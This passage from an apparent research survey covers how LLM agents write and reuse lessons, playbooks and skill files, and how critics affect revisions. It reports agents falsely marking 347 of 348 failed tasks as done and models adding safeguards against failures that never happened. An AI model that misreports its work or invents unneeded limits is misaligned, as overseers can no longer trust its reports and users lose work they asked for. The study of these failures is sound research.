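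Some failures have no cause worth a lesson. A tool that succeeded in 210 of its last 240 runs has a success rate of 87.5%. One more failure lowers that to 87.1%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models would write lessons that led them to switch in such cases. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent had used the better of two tools and hit a random error. The model being tested, one of 11, wrote a lesson about the run using the instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then received both tools' full records, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

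The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant fact replaced it. The effect was more than four times as large when the record included no statement that failures were independent. In those cases a recent failure could signal a lasting fault, so switching wasn't always a clear mistake.

After a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus 5.5's lessons correctly described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

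The experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show how many of the lessons were false. In three examples from Nakayashiki, the lesson recommends trying the other tool after an error during a run. That can be good advice, but the model reading it applied it to the first choice of the next run. A true lesson can mislead if it's unclear when it applies.

Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the writer the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, and letting it say that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. Mistral Large 4 was an exception, whose rate rose from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first change and fell only to 15.2% with the second.

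### Lessons that endorse the mistake

A critic can also describe a real failure and still recommend the behaviour that caused it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this the self-confirmation trap. In their example, a customer wants to change a reservation, and the rules forbid paying for changes with travel certificates. The agent tries a certificate and the system rejects it. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores the advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

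Zhu and colleagues' remedy separates the agent that made the mistake from the model that writes the lesson. Two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four trajectories and writes one to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Three people checked stored lessons from a set of retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The table gives the share of lessons that endorsed a mistake.

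| How the lesson was written | Share that endorsed a mistake |
|---|---|
| The agent reflects on one attempt | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts compared | 11% |
| Separate writer and two reviewers | 5% |

Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons behind these percentages, so the gap between 11% and 5% could represent very few cases. They also compared complete systems, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from using different models, a separate writer or the reviews.

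A second test measures the reviews alone. In a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% were correct, compared with 96.5% of those that both reviewers approved. These figures are consistent with a set of 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong. If the set was that size, one reviewer approved 10 of the wrong lessons and the other approved 8. Both approved 3 of the same wrong lessons, close to the 3.2 expected if their mistakes were independent. Requiring both approvals also rejected 18 of the 100 correct lessons.

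That result is encouraging, given how often the critics in Kohli's panels made the same mistakes. But the reviewers only read the existing evidence and never reran the task, so they could still pass a wrong cause that looked plausible in all four trajectories. Their prompt also placed lessons from earlier tasks in the same field as the official rules, so a false lesson already in memory could influence the review of the next lesson.

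Catching such lessons matters because agents act on them. In selected cases where the agent had retrieved one, the mistake recurred 50% of the time. Removing the lesson lowered that rate to 30%, and correcting it lowered the rate to 20%.

### Keeping the evidence

A system can require each lesson to cite the events that support it. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies models that add safeguards to a game-playing agent, sometimes against failures that never happened. In one version of the experiment, the model must name a game in which the failure occurred, and a judge rejects the safeguard if the record of that game doesn't confirm the failure. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests requiring an agent to cite three concrete failures before it can store a claim that a service is unreliable.

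A citation can show that something happened, but not how often or why. A service that works 95% of the time will fail about three times in 60 calls, so the lesson should cite the successes too. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends comparing passing and failing runs of the same task, because one can't tell from a single failure whether it was a random slip or a recurring fault.

A false lesson may come back after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the agent's logs still contain the actions it took under the lesson. If the lesson told the agent to avoid a tool, a critic reading those logs later will find many attempts without the tool and may write the same lesson again. The paper reports links between earlier and later lessons that fit this pattern, though such links can't prove that one lesson caused the other.

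Their alternative keeps the trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent looks up relevant records and either uses them directly or has a model write temporary guidance, which the system then discards. Old logs can still reflect bad guidance, but the system rereads the evidence for each new task, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't automatically become a permanent rule.

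## Experiments on whether lessons help later attempts

A lesson can be true and still make later attempts worse, so researchers also compare an agent's results with and without its lessons. The designers of the best-known systems all report gains. Zhang and colleagues found that ACE raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld's standard test tasks from 63.7% to 76.2%. Ouyang and colleagues reported that ReasoningBank added 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model, on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Suzgun and colleagues reported the largest gain, with Dynamic Cheatsheet raising the share of Game of 24 puzzles that GPT-4o solved from about 10% to 99%, because the model kept reusing one stored program. Dynamic Cheatsheet helped much less on AppWorld, where no single program solves every task. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026)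 lists a score of 65.5% for it with DeepSeek-V3.1, less than two percentage points above the agent without a memory.

A single before-and-after comparison tests one playbook. It doesn't show whether the same procedure would produce an equally good playbook next time, or whether a few excellent lessons are making up for several bad ones.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *APEX*, where they had Gemini 3 Flash play nine text adventure games 50 times each. In the last five rounds, ACE scored higher than an agent without memory on seven games, but its score fell from 17.2 to 8.4 on one of the others. Reflexion did better than the agent without memory on all nine. On WebArena, ACE raised success on GitLab tasks from 36.3% to 51.6%. But when the team tested whether lessons carried over to different tasks, ACE lowered success on shopping sites from 33.9% to 26.6%. ACE and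 Reflexion were competitors to the team's own method, so the team had little reason to tune them.

The same team found a drawback that may not show up in average scores. In a small maze, Reflexion learned a reliable route to a room worth 40 points and kept taking it. It never found the room worth 80, which the agent without memory sometimes reached by wandering.

### Good and bad playbooks from the same procedure

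Pham and colleagues grew each playbook three times, using the same training tasks in different orders, to see how much the results varied. They ran ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three open-weight models on AppWorld, WebShop (where the agent buys a product that fits a description) and ALFWorld (a simulated household). For ACE on AppWorld, they tried two kinds of feedback, showing the Reflector either the result of every test or only an overall pass or fail. They tested 11 settings for ACE and eight for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

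The table shows five of the ACE settings. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each playbook was tested three times on 134 to 500 new tasks.

| Setting | No playbook | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, every test result | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
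| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 47.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

In the second row, performance rose by about four points in the first run but fell by 48 in the third, with the same model and tasks. A developer who stopped after the first run would therefore report a gain. The worst playbook in the study lowered performance by 69.6 points.

Retesting the same playbook changed its score by at most five points, so larger differences are unlikely to be noise. By that standard, 13 of the 33 ACE playbooks helped, 14 did harm and six made little difference. The ACE playbooks averaged 51.2, compared with 54.4 without a playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet did better, averaging 61.3 compared with 53.8 without a playbook, but its results also varied widely. On WebShop with Qwen3.5-9B, one of its playbooks raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by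 14.0.

On AppWorld, more detailed feedback produced better playbooks for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma, but made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.8-27B's three playbooks averaged 57.1 when the Reflector received every test result and 19.2 when it received only pass or fail. Gemma's averaged 70.5 with every test result and 48.8 with only pass or fail.

Zhang and colleagues reported gains for ACE with a much larger model, so these losses don't refute those gains. Pham and colleagues also switched off their models' reasoning, and a model that reasons before acting might ignore more of the bad advice.

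### Why the harmful rule looked helpful

The AppWorld rule about always supplying an answer, which had 123 helpful tags, came from the first playbook in the table's top row and belonged to a group of 14 related lessons. Together, these lessons had 457 helpful tags and 10 harmful ones, but success fell by an estimated 31.8 points when the group was in the prompt.

Every AppWorld task ends with the same call, so the rule applied to every attempt and had many chances to be tagged. The Reflector was given attempts in which the agent followed the rule, but no matching attempts without it. It was also given only pass or fail results, so it had to guess what the checker required. When Pham and colleagues showed it the failed tests, it never wrote such a rule. All three models wrote harmful rules about final answers when given only pass or fail feedback.

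The tags were less misleading for Qwen3.5-9B, which marked most of its harmful rules as harmful. But over 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effect was only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the tags put the groups in the right order. Keeping only the lessons with the best tags gave an average score of 50.9 on ACE, the same as keeping lessons at random.

### Randomised block curation

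Pham and colleagues' remedy, randomised block curation, replaces the tags with an experiment. A program first sorts the lessons into eight blocks by topic, because one lesson rarely changes the success rate enough to measure. The agent then attempts a series of practice tasks. Before each attempt, the program tosses a coin for every block to decide whether its lessons go into the prompt. The estimated effect of block j is

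θⱼ = E[y | zⱼ = 1] − E[y | zⱼ = 0]

Here y is the score on an attempt, and zⱼ is 1 if the prompt included block j and 0 if it didn't. The effect of block j is the average score with the block minus the average score without it. Coin tosses decide which blocks go in, so the other blocks and hard tasks are equally common in both groups of attempts. In practice the program fits a regression that also adjusts for the difficulty of each task.

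One set of attempts measures the effects of all eight blocks at once. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision. On AppWorld, 684 attempts give each estimate a standard error of at most 3.8 points. That is small enough to detect a loss of 31.8 points, but a block that adds two points could easily appear harmful.

The estimate for a block is its average effect across everything else that might be in the prompt. Suppose two blocks give the same good advice, so each raises the score by ten points when the other is absent and by nothing when the other is present. Each then gets an estimate of five. Removing one block at a time from the full playbook would give both an estimate of zero.

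The program keeps the blocks with positive estimates, starting with the highest, up to 40% of the original playbook's length. It does this for each of the three growth runs, which leaves seven options: three shortened playbooks, three whole ones and no playbook. The agent tries each option on fresh practice attempts, and the program uses whichever scores best.

### How much the curation added

The table gives average scores over all 19 settings. The third and fifth methods, like curation, cut the playbook to at most 40% of its length.

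| What goes into the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook from one run | 55.5 |
| Lessons the system itself rated highest | 53.8 |
| Curated playbook from one run | 61.6 |
| Randomly chosen lessons | 53.9 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.4 |
| Full method: curation, then the best of seven options | 66.9 |

Choosing among whole playbooks did nearly as well as the full method. On AppWorld, testing four options (three playbooks and no playbook) takes 684 practice attempts at the study's rate of 171 per option, while the full method takes about 3,250. It therefore makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to build and test several playbooks before trying anything more elaborate.

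Curation was more useful when every playbook was harmful as a whole. This was true of all three playbooks on WebShop with Qwen3.5-9B, so the simpler method used none of them and scored 43.8. The full method found useful lessons in one of them and scored 49.6. It also did better when playbooks grew for up to ten passes through the training tasks, scoring an average of 3.1 points higher across nine settings. It had no advantage with Dynamic Cheatsheet, perhaps because that method rewrites the whole document, which makes it harder to divide into independent blocks.

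Even when a model saw whether each practice task had succeeded before choosing which lessons to keep, its choices scored lower than curated playbooks from the same runs. Across three settings, its choices averaged 26.6, compared with 37.4 for the playbooks.

The practice tasks have to resemble the real ones. AppWorld's practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, the option that scored best on them did worse on the real tasks than using no playbook, by 7.1 points for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen3.5-9B. The method also needs a checker that can score thousands of attempts, which rules out most writing and research tasks.

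### Lessons from good and bad luck

Playbooks may vary so much partly because of chance in the attempts they are based on. In Nakayashiki's experiment with two tools, models given a lesson written after a random failure of the better tool chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note. All the models knew about the failure, so the experiment also had to separate the lesson's influence from that of the failure itself.

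Each of the 256 invented situations therefore came with four scripted histories, in which the agent had used the better or the worse tool and had either succeeded or failed. When the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse one next in 0.1% of cases, whether they saw the lesson or the irrelevant note. The lesson's effect is the change between success and failure with the lesson, minus the same change with the note:

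(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson had this effect only when models also learned of the failure. When models read the same lesson but were told that the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

Lucky successes had no similar effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that, under ReasoningBank's instructions for failures, the writer has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, even if the agent made no mistake. After a lucky success, the tool's poor record is still a reason not to use it. The scripted agent also gave a reason when it chose the better tool but none when it chose the worse one, which could have contributed to the difference.

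Six of the 11 models accounted for most of the effect. The table shows how often each chose the worse tool after the better one failed at random, with lessons written under three sets of instructions and with the irrelevant note.

| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | Told to judge the decision, not the outcome | Same instructions for success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
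| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed smaller effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no effect. Both changes to the instructions reduced the average rate, but neither worked for every model. It is unclear whether the second change helped because the instructions were neutral or because they let the writer say that nothing needed to change.

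Two obvious safety checks would have missed the problem. The first is to plant a note ordering the model to use the worse tool and see whether it obeys. Kimi K3 never did, and Grok 4.7 did in only four of 1,024 cases, yet both followed their own misleading lessons. The second is to search the lessons for the worse tool's name. Opus 5.5 named the tool in 67% of its lessons but never chose it, while Grok named it in none of its lessons.

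Choosing the wrong tool does more harm when the tools' success rates are further apart. If one works 87.5% of the time and the other 60%, choosing the worse one in 11.6% of cases lowers the average success rate by about three points. At Qwen's rate of wrong choices, the drop is about 11 points.

The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in situations where the agent names a tool but never runs it. Each model read only its own lessons, so a bad result could mean that the model wrote the lesson badly or read it badly. Nakayashiki also didn't test a note that only said the attempt had failed, which might have had some of the same effect. Every failure was random, so the experiment couldn't test whether an instruction that stops models from overreacting to bad luck might also stop them from noticing that a tool has really broken.

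### Experience that goes out of date

A lesson can be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later because a tool has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a field was named "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. If an agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and created an event without participants.

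Six models each completed one task and then a similar one, on either the same version or the other. Agents without experience did only the second task. When the documentation left out a necessary detail, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

Experience therefore raised success by 37 points when nothing had changed and lowered it by 40 when something had. At those rates, it raises average success as long as the chance of a change is below about 48%. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, so valid experience could add at most 12 points, while outdated experience reduced success to between 26% and 49%. Experience then can't raise average success if the chance of a change is 24% or more, though it can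 still save time.

Agents with experience searched the documentation before their first change to the stored data in at most 6% of runs, whether the experience was valid or not. Many used the old field name even when the tool definition in their prompt listed the new one. With complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done.

In these tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation, so the agents could copy their old request directly. Xu and colleagues also stored the experience in three other forms: a memory file, retrieved notes, and a reusable script with a note. On tasks that required information from the earlier task, outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 points when stored in these forms, compared with 53 points when it was in the conversation. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value.

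Warnings helped little unless they appeared next to the request. When the documentation was complete, telling agents with outdated experience that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered it to 29%, because agents followed the instruction on the first task and ignored it on the second. Placing the same instruction next to the request raised success to 99%. When the documentation was incomplete, success with this placement was only 25%, because the answer was missing.

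Having the agent read back what it had stored raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it. However, the agent needed more model calls than it did with valid experience: 2.2 times as many with complete documentation and 3.4 times as many without it.

Researchers can miss this problem if they write the agent's memories themselves. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own history with a hand-written one that included a check of the result, success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. The agents copied the check along with the outdated request.

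### Testing a lesson before storing it

Some lessons are too broad. For example, "Always fill in a return date" helps an agent book round trips but causes mistakes on one-way bookings. Tang and colleagues tested lessons on tasks that resembled the original and on tasks that looked similar but needed different behaviour. Many lessons helped on the first kind but did harm on the second. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and adding a condition for when the lesson applies fixed some of them.

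The system writes each lesson with a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected result and a way to check it. In the flight example, the lesson applies only if the task asks for a round trip. The agent then tries the lesson on three sets of tasks: by default, eight where it should help, 16 likely counterexamples, and 16 that the agent could already do. The system stores the lesson only if it raises the score on the first set by at least three points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the score on the third by no more than one point. If the failures share a pattern, the system may narrow the condition once and test again.

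In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 improved results on the tasks they were meant for but failed the other tests, including 22.8% of the counterexamples on average. A system that checked only for improvement would also have stored these 101.

When the researchers removed the counterexamples, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the average AppWorld score fell from 78.8 to 75.8. Replacing the measured tests with a language model's judgement lowered the score further, to 74.1. These comparisons within one system are better evidence than the system's lead over its rivals, because the table comparing it with them mixes different models and set-ups.

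Eight tasks are too few to detect a small benefit from a lesson. If each task is scored right or wrong, one extra success adds 12.5 points, when only three are required. In the extreme case where every result is a coin toss, a useless lesson would show a gain about 40% of the time. The counterexamples are better at catching serious harm, since one failure in 16 exceeds the 5% limit. But a lesson that fails on 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

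### Skill files written by people and by models

A skill file is a longer kind of lesson, stored as a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. People write many of them, so researchers can compare human advice with a model's. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks and used a program to check the results. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

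Those gains are probably larger than a typical user would see because, while building the benchmark, the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The average also includes some losses. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which skills lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case.

With three of the 18 combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. The agent then succeeded less often than it did without any skills.

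| Agent and model | Effect of human-written skills | Effect of the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The records showed three causes. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some used up effort on writing the files that they needed for the task, and some files contained errors stated with confidence. But the agents wrote these skill files before attempting anything, so the experiment tests advice from general knowledge rather than lessons from experience.

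An agent also has to load a good skill when it needs it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the skills supplied with a task, and that many failures came afterwards. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also tested agents with irrelevant skills added from a collection of 34,000. Agents performed best when told which skills to load, worse when they chose for themselves, and worst when the irrelevant skills were among the choices. The overall drop was substantial.

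Models write much better skills when they can test and revise them. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks. With human-written skills, the model succeeded 56.4% of the time. It then studied records of failed attempts, proposed up to four revisions of each skill and tested them, while a separate reviewer rejected unusable versions. With the resulting skills, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, about the same as with human-written ones, and 60.7% after it had also improved its own instructions for revising skills.

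The human authors had a harder job in one respect, because SkillsBench required them to write skills for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, whereas GPT-6 Luna could revise its skills after seeing scored attempts. The 4.3-point lead also amounts to fewer than four of the 83 tasks.

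## Revision experiments in which the result is checked

A critic's edit can fail because the critic doesn't find a real error, the change it proposes is unsound, the reviser doesn't adopt the change, or the new version is no better. Scoring only the final version doesn't reveal which of these happened. It can also overstate the critic's effect, because a model often improves a draft on a second try without any criticism.

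Researchers can check revised mathematics against an answer key and revised code against a test suite. For stories and research reports, they mostly rely on scores from another model, which are weaker evidence.

### Early results on self-correction

Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) produced a large average gain, but not in mathematics, where the model usually found no errors in its own work. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its reasoning without outside information (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*). The models struggled to correct themselves, and their performance sometimes fell. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises the result as a drop on every benchmark.

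Revision lowers accuracy when it changes more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. This can't happen if an answer key tells the model which answers to revise, because the right ones are left alone. An experiment that uses a key this way therefore overstates the gain for a user who doesn't have one. Pressure without information lowers accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models perform worse when a user challenges their answers.

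By 2024, researchers were training models specifically to find errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), is a GPT-4 model trained to point out bugs in code. A critic like this can catch more real bugs by flagging more passages, but it will also invent more bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT has a setting that controls this trade-off. For each input, a program searches over 28 samples and picks the critique with the highest value of

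reward score + L × number of highlighted passages

A critique's total score is its reward score plus L times the number of passages it highlights. The reward score comes from a model trained to predict which critiques people prefer. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and highlights three passages, while another has a reward score of 1.7 and highlights five. The first has the higher total when L = 0.1 (2.3 to 2.2), but the second does when L = 0.2 (2.7 to 2.6). The researchers tried four values of L and normally used one that gave about four highlights per critique.

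The best setting depends on who receives the critique. A programmer who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds may want a long list of possible problems, but a model that acts on every item could break working code.

### Rewarding critics for the revision

Later work began to train critics on whether their critiques led to better revisions. In Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, a critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the model that wrote the draft produces five revisions from each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the draft in both orders, which gives ten verdicts per critique. The critique's reward is the share of verdicts that favour the revision, with ties counting as half.

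For comparison, the researchers trained the same critics to write critiques that a judge model preferred without seeing any revisions. They had GPT-4 compare revisions with drafts on new prompts. Averaged over five critics, revisions scored 70.7% before training, 73.3% after training on preferred critiques and 81.0% after training on the results of revision. Training on the results of revision also did best on ten benchmarks with known answers or code tests, so the gain doesn't depend only on a model's opinion. Training a critic to write critiques that a judge prefers on reading them therefore seems an inefficient way to make it useful.

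A critic trained this way may become less useful as the reviser improves and starts to make different mistakes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*No More Stale Feedback*, 2026) trained an agent and its critic together. Across four kinds of task, including online shopping and simulated science experiments, a small Qwen model averaged 77.9 with this method and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary version had no critic, so the difference reflects the whole method and not just the effect of training the two together. The researchers also found that a frozen critic's feedback became less useful as the agent improved, which is their evidence for training both.

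Their reward also takes account of how good the first attempt was. If s₀ is the score before the critique and s₁ the score after it, the critic receives

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

where η is a small constant. Ignoring η, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 costs 0.69, so a critic loses a lot by damaging work that was nearly right.

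### Precise criticism that changes little

*Precise but Uncoupled*, published in July 2026, measured detection, uptake and repair separately on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of organising copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem into parts, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer passes it or sends it back with advice. The executor can acknowledge the advice without changing its answer. In one recorded case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

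In the discussion, three peers work on a shared answer, and who speaks next depends on a poll of their confidence. Once they have a candidate answer, each peer can approve, reject or revise it. The group submits an answer only when all three approve.

The table includes a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems. Final accuracy counts the problems a system solved within its allowed number of submissions, with feedback after each failed one.

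| Measure | Pipeline, gpt-oss-120b | Discussion, gpt-oss-120b | Pipeline, Gemma 3 | Discussion, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that point to real errors | 86.1% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| Uptake of useful criticism | 33.6% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 74.2% |
| Repair rate after useful criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the pipeline changed its answer after 1,766 of 5,253 useful criticisms, and the discussion changed its answer after 4,876 of 5,214. These changes fixed the answer about 15% of the time in the pipeline and 31% of the time in the discussion. The discussion therefore repaired more answers partly because it acted on useful criticism 2.8 times as often, and partly because its changes were twice as likely to succeed.

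Higher uptake also makes false alarms more harmful. When a reviewer wrongly objected to a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the discussion 71%. The discussion also produced more false alarms. Out of 100 warnings, the pipeline would repair about four wrong answers and change one right answer, while the discussion would repair about 18 wrong answers and change ten right ones. The discussion's net gain is still larger, but by much less than the repair rates suggest.

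This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uptake, because the two systems also differ in who sees the current answer, how the agents communicate and who must approve a submission. The discussion averaged 4.2 rounds of reflection per problem, compared with 1.2 for the pipeline, and generated about 50% more text. The discussion's approval rule affects uptake directly, because a single peer's objection stops the group from submitting.

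Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only the pipeline, requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism. Uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer.

In another version, the researchers put the criticism directly into the executor's working context. Final accuracy was 86.3%, slightly higher than in the original pipeline, and they see this as support for presenting criticism more directly. Uptake was 22.7%, higher than in the version with forced acknowledgement but 11 points lower than in the original, so the experiment doesn't show that more uptake caused better results.

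The repeat with Gemma is stronger evidence against treating uptake as the goal. The discussion had eight times the pipeline's uptake but scored seven points lower. A single copy of Gemma that could retry after a failed submission solved 60.5% of the problems, slightly more than the discussion. A single copy of gpt-oss-120b with retries solved 78.8% and used about an eighth as much text as the pipeline.

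### Larger critics and larger revisers

A critique can also fail because the reviser can't carry it out. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 1,000 writing tasks. The experiment replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and reviser the same, then replaced the reviser while keeping the draft and critique the same. A model judge rated how good each critique looked and how closely the revision followed it, and the benchmark's own evaluator scored the writing.

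The table shows the four fairest comparisons. Changes are measured on a ten-point scale, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| What changed | Rated quality of critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen critic, 8 to 32 | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen reviser, 8 to 32 | Same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama critic, 8 to 70 | +0.33 | About 0 | +0.15 |
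| Llama reviser, 8 to 70 | Same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

In all five tests of critic size, the larger critic wrote better-rated critiques, but they improved the writing by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more than the smaller critic's did. A larger reviser added 0.31 to 0.56 points in four tests. For the pairs in the table, enlarging the reviser helped two to three times as much as enlarging the critic.

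Part of the reviser's advantage may come from writing ability. A larger model can usually write a better story than a smaller one, so it might have improved the draft just as much without a critique. The experiment on model size didn't include revisions made without a critique for comparison. Larger models' revisions followed the critique more closely, which suggests that they use feedback better, but doesn't show how much this contributed to the gain.

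One example shows how a better-rated critique can be less useful. The task was a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and conflict. The 8-billion-parameter critic proposed local changes, such as adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the reviser made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the same small reviser adopted only isolated parts of it. The reviser scored 3.50 for following this critique and 8.75 for following the simpler one. Kim and colleagues selected this case to illustrate the problem, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

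They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with a reward based on whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it and whether that aspect of the draft improves. Its critiques raised an 8-billion-parameter reviser's writing score by 2.78 points on a 100-point scale. Critiques from gpt-oss-120b, which is 15 times the size but was not trained this way, raised it by 1.49 points.

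The quality of a critique can still matter a great deal. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts wrote critiques to correct a model's video captions. How accurate, complete and constructive the critiques were strongly affected models later trained on them. The critiques mostly concerned facts, such as whether the camera moved or which hand a person raised, and the experts revised each one until the corrected caption was accurate. There is no comparable way to check a judge's rating of advice about a story.

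### What revision achieves without a critic

To measure how much a critique adds, researchers need to compare it with an instruction to revise that contains no criticism. Kim and colleagues made this comparison using the same drafts and the same 8-billion-parameter reviser throughout.

| What the reviser received | Gain on the 100-point writing scale |
|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
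| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained gpt-oss-120b critique of this draft | +1.49 |
| A trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

Simply asking for an improved draft produced about two thirds of the gain seen with gpt-oss-120b's critiques, and about a third of the gain seen with the trained critic's. With gpt-oss-120b's critiques, the final version scored 1.49 points higher than the draft, but the critiques accounted for about half a point of that, so comparing only the two versions would overstate their effect. Critiques of a different draft helped less, which shows that the content of a critique matters.

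*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, November 2026) used a similar control but measured how much research proposals changed instead of how good they were. In each run, GPT-4o read the title and abstract of one of 150 computer science papers, proposed the next paper and revised its proposal twice. Aguilar Martín used embeddings to measure how similar each proposal was to the original paper.

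In one version, a second call to GPT-4o wrote a review of up to 80 words on whether the proposal was a genuine follow-up or a rephrasing of the original paper, and what would make it stronger. Over the two revisions, similarity to the original paper fell by 0.063. In the control, where the model was told only to revise its proposal and write an improved version, similarity fell by 0.045, which is 71% of the drop with a reviewer.

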